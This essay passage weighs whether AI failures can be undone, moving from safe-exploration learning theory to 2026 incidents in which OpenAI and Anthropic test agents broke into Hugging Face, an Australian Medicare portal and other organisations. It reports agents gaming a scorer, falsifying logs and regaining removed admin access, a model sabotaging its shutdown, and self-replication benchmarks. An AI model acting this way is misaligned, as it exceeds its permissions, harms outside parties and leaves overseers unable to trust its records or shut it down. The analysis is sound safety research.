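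The average error rate does not show this difference. Over 1,000 rounds, the average chance of catastrophe per round is about 0.65 percent for the slow learner and 0.06 percent for the fast one, and both averages keep falling towards zero. Either would be very good for a search company, but survival depends on the sum of the risks. The fast learner's total never exceeds 0.65, while the slow learner's reaches about 6.5 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing without limit, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

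Even the fast learner faces a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the first round and a 45 percent chance within the first ten, compared with 50 percent over all time. Nearly all the danger comes before it has had much to learn from. To have a good chance of surviving, a learner has to be careful from the beginning. For example, if it keeps its risk to one in a million in each of 1,000 rounds, its total risk is only 0.1 percent.

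### An agent that tries everything

It is hard to be careful without knowing which actions are dangerous. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to know which is which, so it can only guess, and it cannot correct a wrong guess.

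*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result that casts doubt on whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could find a way around this, at least for one important class of agents. These agents are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it then is. The requirement is weak in that an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if it makes the best of the trap, but very demanding in that it has to hold in every such environment.

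Suppose an agent stops trying some course of action after a hundred attempts. There is a possible environment that looks exactly like the real one up to that point, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would fail in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything forever. The proof assumes that the agent has not already found near-maximal reward that lasts forever, since it would then have no reason to look further.

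If the agent repeatedly tries something that has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving a thousand. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any opportunity to destroy itself. They argue that an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it was incapacitated in this sense. Psychiatric hospital staff, for example, know that a person can use even a pen for self-harm.

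The theorem doesn't predict that real AI systems will destroy themselves. Commercial products don't have to find the best possible behaviour in every computable environment, and the proof doesn't establish when the destruction would happen. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee of finding the best behaviour. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis by its probability, may at some point judge that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

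The result shows that a learner can't be certain of finding the best behaviour by experiment and also be safe from fatal experiments. It must either accept some ignorance or get information another way.

### Asking a mentor

The obvious alternative is to ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies when this works. In each round of its model, an agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that it has done so in every earlier round. Its objective is the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all the rounds, as in the example of the slow and fast learners.

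The agent never sees these probabilities. In real life we find out only whether a catastrophe happened, and we may learn very little about the risk from a clean record. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per round has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one. Its chance of getting through 100,000 rounds is less than one in 20,000.

The researchers wanted the agent's total additional risk compared with the mentor to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also wanted the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help to shrink to zero, because an agent that asks every time is useless.

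They first proved that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose the agent will make 100 million decisions and may ask 10,000 questions. The situations it meets fall into a million equal groups, each with one safe action and one risky action, and knowing the safe action in one group doesn't help in the others. The agent can ask about at most 1 percent of the groups and has to guess in the rest, so it makes roughly 50 million wrong choices. In the construction behind the proof, the average wrong choice can carry as little as a one in four million chance of catastrophe. But 50 million of them leave the agent with about a four in a million chance of surviving, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

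This is a worst case, and the mentor's behaviour in it follows no pattern at all. The positive result applies when there is a pattern that an ordinary learning program could pick up in a world without catastrophes. Imagine a doctor who orders further tests whenever a spot on an X-ray is larger than a certain size. An AI assistant has to learn only one number to copy this rule. (Formally, the set of rules the mentor might be following must have a limited complexity, and for some sets the situations must also not be concentrated on the hardest cases.)

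The agent also needs what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the difference between them. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place.

Under these conditions, a fairly simple method works. The agent keeps a collection of candidate rules, asks the mentor about a small random sample of situations, and gives less weight to rules that disagree with the answers. Most of the time it follows the rules that have done well. But before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever taken the same action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor.

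Learning from the random questions limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Suppose the agent made 1,000 mistakes, each in a situation so close to one the mentor had handled that it added at most one in a million to the risk. Together they would add at most 0.1 percent. Plaut and colleagues proved that, with the right settings, the total added risk tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, and the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds. A learner that could learn the mentor's rule where mistakes are harmless can therefore also learn it where they are fatal, provided that it can ask for help.

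This result requires both the mentor and local generalisation. The impossible case above had a perfect mentor, and similar situations had similar risks, but there was no pattern to learn. The researchers also show that without local generalisation, the agent can fail even when the mentor follows a simple rule.

The guarantee is limited by how safe the mentor is. If the mentor makes a fatal error on average once in 1,000 decisions, the chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is 37 percent, and an agent that copies the mentor perfectly will do no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that in high-stakes uses the mentor should be almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists for an application, perhaps people should avoid that application.

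### Learning to do well, not just to survive

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by achieving nothing, so a result about survival alone is of limited use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. In this setting, the agent's actions affect which situations it meets later, some situations are impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent when it fails. The agent's total reward is compared with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent gets trapped in a bad situation that the mentor would have avoided, it is still measured against the reward the mentor would have earned by avoiding it.

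They proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions again become rare. The intuition for getting from survival to reward is that, if each round is worth at most one unit, an agent that strays irrecoverably can lose at most about T units over T rounds. If its total chance of straying is p, it loses at most about pT on average, which is a negligible share of T once p is close to zero. This argument would fail for a learner whose *average* risk was falling but whose total risk was not, such as the slow learner above.

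The share of decisions that require a question falls very slowly, however. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on questions over T decisions is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With one number, the bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions, or 3 percent. With ten numbers, it is more than half a million. The share then falls to 10 percent only after 10²² decisions, and an X-ray would take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ready for practical use. Their agent begins with no experience, and they suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

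They also assume that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are. In practice, this would require a nearly faultless detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is a major unsolved problem in machine learning.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot pick it up again. The paper proposes an algorithm that learns to detect such irreversible states and ask for help, so that a person need not watch the robot constantly. The robot cannot undo its mistake, but the larger system can survive it because a person can put the object back, so whether an error is final depends on who else can act.

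### Staying close to what is familiar

A mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every copy of a widely used system. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) asked whether an agent can manage without one if it can always do nothing. In their model, doing nothing earns zero, while acting can earn at most one unit but lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar type of situation, and that the results of acting cannot change too sharply as situations become less familiar.

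This last assumption lets the agent put a limit on its losses. Suppose acting earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and its value can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance. One unit away, the agent could lose at most 1.5, which is small enough to risk in order to learn something. A thousand units away, it could lose nearly 2,000. In Liaw and Plaut's method, the agent experiments only within a trusted region around what is familiar, and stops acting in any part of it where there is evidence that acting does harm. They proved that the agent's average regret then tends to zero, as long as the situations keep coming from the same source.

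Caution cannot help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent will face 1,000 situations, all 1,000 units away from anything it knows. If acting is beneficial, an agent that always does nothing gives up 1,000 units. If acting is harmful, a single attempt could lose 999. The agent learns nothing by doing nothing, so it cannot find out which is true without risking a large loss. Liaw and Plaut proved that no method can guarantee low regret in such a case.

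Their agent still learns by trial and error, but only where errors are survivable. Applied to the search precedent, the theory suggests that pure trial and error needs survivable errors, but that a learner can do without them if it can ask someone competent, similar cases are informative, and that person's choices have a pattern it can learn. Without anyone to ask, the learner needs a safe way to do nothing and enough familiar situations to experiment in.

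These models may also be too pessimistic in one respect. Plaut and colleagues point out that someone who gets serious but not fatal food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their model has no such near misses, because the agent learns only from the mentor. If dangerous AI failures usually came with milder versions, developers could learn from those without risking the worst. We cannot tell from the theory how often such milder failures occur.

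### If the system is more capable than its supervisors

A surgical robot with an experienced surgeon beside it nearly meets the conditions for learning with a mentor. It is much less clear that an AI system better than any human at its work would meet them.

The mentor does not have to be more capable than the agent. In all of these models, the mentor shows what they would do and never has to judge the agent's plan. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. They proved that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and in a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor it performed better. Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 proof by Kosoy that an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof requires a finite number of situations.

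The difficulty comes when the best action is one no human would take. People want highly capable AI partly because it might find plans they would never have thought of. A human's own choices are little help in judging whether such a plan is safe, so the human has to evaluate the plan instead. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is harder because some very dangerous sequences of actions are too complex and unfamiliar to occur to anyone. A mentor may avoid them only for that reason, and might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed them. A mentor who is safe when demonstrating actions can therefore be unsafe when approving them. For example, a bank clerk who would never accidentally carry out an elaborate fraud involving forty companies might approve each of its payments.

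The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model also follows a fixed policy that the agent cannot influence. A real supervisor gets tired and can be fooled, like the operator who rates sentences in Yudkowsky's example. The model's agent asks for help whenever its rule requires it, but a trained system might not ask if doing so made it less likely to get what its training had led it to pursue.

Local generalisation may also fail. Plaut and colleagues note that if the danger from a spot on an X-ray rose abruptly at 3 mm, then a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would not be similar, and a good description of the cases would have to reflect this. Their agent doesn't need the full description, but it does need to know which past cases are close to the present one. An AI that manages a company's payments may see almost the same screen before and after someone accidentally removes its spending limit. If it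 behaved well only because the limit would have stopped it from doing anything else, its record is a poor guide to what it will do without the limit. A version of the same problem arises when people use tests on weaker AI to predict how stronger AI will behave.

A more capable system might be better than its supervisors at detecting that a situation is new. But the supervisors would then depend on the system to flag when it needed supervision, and they would have trouble finding cases it failed to flag. Developers could avoid some of this by limiting the system to actions people can demonstrate and situations close to ones people have already handled. They would then lose much of the benefit of a system more capable than themselves, and a competitor might not accept the same limits.

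## Which AI failures have been undone, and what would make one permanent?

All known AI failures have so far been survivable. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into the computers of at least five outside organisations. (An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running programs or opening websites.) Staff could still respond every time, but they sometimes took months to notice and could not undo all of the harm.

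None of these failures was permanent in the sense that worries critics. That kind of failure has not happened yet. Critics usually mean copies of a system that nobody can recall, damage that outlasts the system, dependence too deep for people to switch the system off safely, or the loss of the people or tools that could correct it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some agents reached the internet on 8 July, and agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never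 intended to release.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared channel that OpenAI had not intended to provide. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

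The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

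This is a proxy failure like those in search. A spammer who wants a better rank can only change web pages, but these agents broke into the systems of a company that had no part in the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the system offline and tightened its settings, and the tests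 resumed on 7 July. A day later, the agents were on the internet again, and the managers responsible for security incidents still didn't understand that agents were cooperating.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

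By then the attack had been over for a week. It faded after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then. OpenAI's corrections therefore did not stop this attack, but they made a repeat less likely. OpenAI cancelled the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had shut down the research model and its close relatives and locked away their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

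Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but the agents had also downloaded four private collections of its code. One agent had copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face can delete the public copy, but not any copies other people made while it was available.

### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding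 between Anthropic and an outside testing company about how the tests were set up.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on, obtaining credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library of code. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the date was 2026. The package ran on 15 real computers in the hour or so before the library's security system removed it. The third model, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

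Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison. Even the model that stopped had already broken into a company's application.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

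The slowest correction followed an intrusion into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around a block on some of the portal's information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

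OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during a review it had begun because of the Hugging Face incident, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. That was 54 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament in November, adds that nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

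The Australian government's own systems had not detected anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the victim knew | What nobody could restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, 8 days after the break-in began | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | Privacy of four code collections and some data |
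| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | 23–24 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest case | From 27 July, when Anthropic began contacting them | Privacy of data and credentials |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August, 54 days later | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email | Privacy of internal files and settings |

### How reassuring is this record?

An optimist can fairly say that trial and error worked. The damage was limited, the developers could still change or shut down their systems, and people learned from what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work while they improved their safeguards. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament and described new controls.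 In November, the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report such incidents and would set up a regulator that could penalise them. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both companies had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. For now, they can still choose whether to tell the victim, and the government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027.

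These incidents are also the kind of near miss that the mathematical models in the previous section leave out. People learned from them that agents under test could break into other people's computers, and no hospital or power grid was lost in the process.

However, AI failures probably go unnoticed for longer on average than these three cases suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare and April incidents only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted them to search old records. If that attack had come in December instead of July, the April incidents might have stayed hidden for eight months. The table also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, because they have no detection time.

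In every case, the intrusion was over before the developer noticed it. The delay did little harm, partly because the agents had narrow aims and did little with the access they gained. If they had been trying to destroy data, OpenAI would have been eight days too late to help Hugging Face. Developers cannot count on agents always having such narrow aims.

Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behaviour. That may be true, but developers have to test a model before they know which safeguards it needs, and these companies switched some safeguards off for testing. Outsiders therefore had the least protection when the companies knew least about the model.

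Premise 4 of the objection is only that some AI failures may be unbounded, irreversible, or able to disable the correction process. Read literally, it is already true, because nobody can make exposed data private again. But a fake download page on Bing also led to an irreversible theft of data, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish AI from search. The distinction depends on failures that would be far larger, or that people could not stop.

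The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses such failures as "loss of control", meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The experts judged that current systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. They also reported wide disagreement about how likely it is. The review came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, so it does not include the year's most relevant evidence.

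### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can change it or shut it down. Once other people have the weights, the company can correct its own copy but not theirs.

This has already happened with models that were not very dangerous. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta requested their removal but could not get them back. Many companies now publish weights deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can remove the models' safeguards.

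Even inside a single company, it can be hard to find every copy of a model. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July it found another version still running on its own computers, which it had full authority to search.

A common reply is that a leaked model does nothing until someone runs it, and large models need expensive chips. Newer models also overtake old ones, so defenders will often have better AI than anyone using a leaked copy. This is a good argument about most models released so far. It is weaker for a model that can help someone do lasting damage in a single use, because the copy only has to be capable enough for that use, even if defenders have better models.

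Copies would be much harder to deal with if the system made them itself. To spread without human help, an AI system would have to obtain money or computing power, copy its weights to the new computers, start itself there and keep running. Its survival would then depend on how fast people removed the copies. If each copy makes an average of 1.1 further copies before somebody shuts it down, ten copies become almost 1,200 after 50 generations. If the average is only 0.9, the expected number after the same 50 generations is 0.05, so the whole population has almost certainly died out. People could therefore eliminate the system without catching every copy at once, as long as they kept the average below one.

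The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has measured how close models are to replicating themselves. Its researchers divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, copying them to new computers, and staying on those computers. *RepliBench* (2025) tested five models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the models was a credible threat but they were improving quickly.

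In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. It still thought an attempt would probably fail in the real world, and it had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously.

A model that succeeds at most of the separate steps may still be unlikely to complete them all. For example, a model with a 60 percent chance at each of four steps has only a 13 percent chance of completing all four in one attempt. But software can try again, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack shared what they learned, so a failure by one could help the next. The published results also come from models older than those involved in the 2026 incidents, so they probably understate what the newest models can do.

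The incidents are mixed evidence. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials, gained administrator access and used an outside account to store material, all of which would help a system trying to spread. But Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escape. The agents had broken into other computers to complete their tasks, and running more copies of themselves there would not obviously have helped.

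Sceptics also point out that a copy has to keep paying for rented computers, and that the companies renting them out can close its account. Ordinary malicious software survives more easily because it can run on almost any machine. Conficker, a program that began spreading between Windows computers in 2008, was still on about 400,000 of them in 2015, years after Microsoft had published a fix. A leading AI model could not survive this way because an office laptop cannot run it. This protection will weaken if smaller models become capable enough to spread, since more computers could run them.

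### Damage that outlasts the system

Some failures would be permanent even if people could switch the system off immediately, because switching it off would not bring back anyone it had already killed. In December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas for a few hours and killed thousands of people.

The Bhopal disaster was irreversible, but the world as a whole survived it, and the operators of other factories could learn from it. An AI failure would have to be much larger to threaten people's ability to correct errors at all. Critics most often give the example of an engineered disease, because it would keep spreading after the AI system that helped design it was gone, and whoever started it might be unable to stop it.

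The evidence that AI could help with this is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is a cautious standard, because it can be met either when the danger is real or when the tests are too crude to settle the question. It is also easier to test whether a model can answer written questions about biology than whether it can help someone grow a virus in a laboratory.

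The sceptics' main reply is that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice or stop him. Once an outbreak has begun, doctors can isolate patients and develop vaccines, perhaps with AI's help. These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot's advice would be enough to cause a catastrophe. But these safeguards can only make a disaster less likely or reduce the number of deaths, and can't reverse the harm already done.

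A search company can let a new kind of spam appear and then build a filter for it, but a government can't handle pandemics this way, even if it would eventually learn a lot from each one.

### Dependence that makes switching off unaffordable

A failure can also persist because people choose not to switch the system off, since doing so would hurt them more than the fault does, at least in the short term.

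Suppose a country's banks use an AI system to approve payments, and a fault in it costs $1 million a day. If staff needed 30 days to take over, and the disruption cost $50 million a day, switching the system off would cost $1.5 billion. That would be worth it only if the banks expected the fault to last more than four years. If the experienced staff had left and their replacements needed 300 days to learn the work, switching off would cost $15 billion, and the banks would have to expect the fault to last more than 41 years. Losing the staff who could work without the system would make the same fault ten times as expensive to remove.

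Some evidence suggests that people can lose skills in this way. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the drop, and it did not show that the decline was permanent.

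Dependence can also be emotional or commercial. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users were so upset that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Their protests only delayed its removal from ChatGPT until February 2026. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was able to stop all use of the main research model by 25 July, less than a week after its investigation began, possibly in part because only a small number of employees had ever used it and no business depended on it.

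*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most worrying version of this argument. It argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to insist, even if no AI system attacks anyone. Christiano imagined a similar world, in which things slowly get worse although no single decision matters much.

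Sceptics can take some encouragement from past cases in which societies gave up harmful technologies they depended on. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and drivers, refineries and carmakers all came to rely on it. Rich countries mostly gave it up first. According to the UN Environment Programme, almost all low- and middle-income countries were still using it in 2002, and the last country, Algeria, stopped selling it only in 2021. Correction took most of a century, even though doctors had warned about lead poisoning from the start. AI could be harder to give up than leaded petrol, because it could make itself more useful each year and advise governments on whether to ban it.

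### Loss of the people or tools that correct errors

The remaining route is the one that premise 3 excludes for search spam, in which a failure disables the correction process itself.

An accident can disable the tools needed to repair it. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. It also cut off the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix the problem, so some of them had to go to the data centres in person, where tight security slowed them down. The company took about six hours to restore its services. The engineers succeeded because they could still enter the buildings and nothing was deliberately obstructing the repair.

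An AI system might interfere with its own correction because doing so helps it complete a task. In the Hugging Face case, the agents researched ways to change or delete the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the records they examined were false in places, though always on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not the investigators. But the investigators depended on the same records, so an agent that misleads a scorer can also mislead a human without meaning to.

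OpenAI's repairs were vulnerable too. On 19 July, agents that were based on a different model and had taken no part in the original break-in found material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the internal system. Engineers can usually repair a fault in ordinary software without another program undoing their work, but here one group of agents had made the repairs easier for the next group to undo.

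Wijk and colleagues also had too much to read: more than a thousand records, each extremely long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the people best placed to correct a failure were already relying on AI to tell them what had happened.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell a model they are about to shut it down. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a shutdown would follow. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown program, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, suspected that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems first. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the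 models they tested stopped resisting.

That explanation makes it less likely that o3 wanted to survive. It does less to remove the practical concern, because people often give unclear instructions, and resisting shutdown is a problem even if the model is only trying to finish its task. However, o3 could only edit files in a small test environment, and its operators could have ended the experiment at any time by stopping the program from outside.

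The strongest reason to doubt that an AI failure could be permanent is that correction does not depend on any one person or tool. Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help, and the library that hosted Claude's malicious package removed it before Anthropic knew it existed. To prevent correction, an AI system would have to disable many separate organisations, some of which it might not know about, or gain enough power that they could not stop it. Whether any system could do that depends largely on how capable AI becomes and how quickly.

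### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and think people can remain in control throughout. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. A company may build a very capable system, but someone still has to give it control of a factory or a bank account. They argue that businesses will rarely do this until the system has proved reliable in less important work.

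Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of *resilience*, which means preparing society to cope better when harm occurs, without having to predict which failure will come. For example, a request for a persuasive email does not always show whether the user is selling shoes or impersonating a bank. They therefore put more trust in defences that act after the model has produced its output, such as the filters that email services already use against fraud. These work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

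For the same reason, they oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies. They think such policies would be hard to enforce as the cost of building models falls. If people depended on only two or three models, a single flaw could affect everyone, and fewer outsiders would be able to study the models or build defences.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. The code library's automatic checks limited the harm from Claude's package to about an hour, although nobody had designed them for an AI system that treated its environment as a simulation. But two of the organisations in Anthropic's disclosure noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and the Australian government noticed nothing until it read an email. Organisations have resilience only if someone has funded it, and the victims of an AI failure may not know that they need it.

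The incidents are harder to reconcile with the idea that systems will get power only after they have earned it. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face and to the Medicare portal's internal files without permission. At least in the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, they did so before the companies had finished testing what the models could do. Narayanan and Kapoor could plausibly reply that better security would have prevented this and that companies now have strong reasons to improve it, but their argument would then depend on security holding against systems that are getting better at breaking it.

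Publishing a model's weights makes society more resilient, because many people can examine the model and build defences, and society does not depend on one company to notice a problem. But once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Openness is the better choice if most failures do moderate harm and give defenders time to respond, but not if even a few could do enormous harm at once.

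## Does advanced AI leave only a few chances to get it right?

If AI systems ever become able to overpower humanity, people will have to keep control of them with no chance to try again after a failure. That calls for great care, but it doesn't show that people will probably fail. The risk depends mainly on how much developers can learn from weaker systems first. Almost everyone in this debate expects them to learn something, but people disagree about whether it will be enough, and the evidence so far doesn't settle the question.

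### Four claims in one premise

As people usually argue for it, the few-chances premise combines four claims:

- (a) At some point, AI systems will be able to disempower humanity if they try.
- (b) If they did so, people would never get another chance.
- (c) Tests on earlier, safer systems won't teach developers enough to prevent this.
- (d) Failure is not very unlikely.

Together, claims (a) and (b) mean that humanity faces a *critical try*, an attempt whose failure would prevent further attempts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that critical tries are part of ordinary life. When he sips from a new bottle of water, he trusts that it contains no deadly poison. He won't learn from the mistake if he is wrong, but he drinks because he is very unlikely to be wrong.

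Suppose one bottle in a billion contains poison. Someone who drinks three bottles a day for 80 years makes almost 88,000 critical tries, but their risk of being poisoned is still less than one in 10,000. Two critical tries that each have a one in three chance of failure are far more dangerous, because the chance that at least one fails is 56 percent. Someone can therefore accept (a) and (b) and remain calm about AI, as long as they reject (d).

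The drinker is confident because of experience with other bottles very similar to this one. Engineers working on something new have to create that experience. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which succeeded the first time because people had practised in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one. He thinks much of the worry about critical tries comes from the separate claim (c), that nobody can get this kind of practice for AI.

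Either of claims (c) and (d) can also be true without the other. AI systems might not turn out to be *schemers*, meaning AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power later. As Carlsmith notes, developers could then be safe without knowing how to prevent scheming. Conversely, developers could learn everything they needed to know from tests, but a company racing its competitors could still ignore the results.

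### Yudkowsky's three examples

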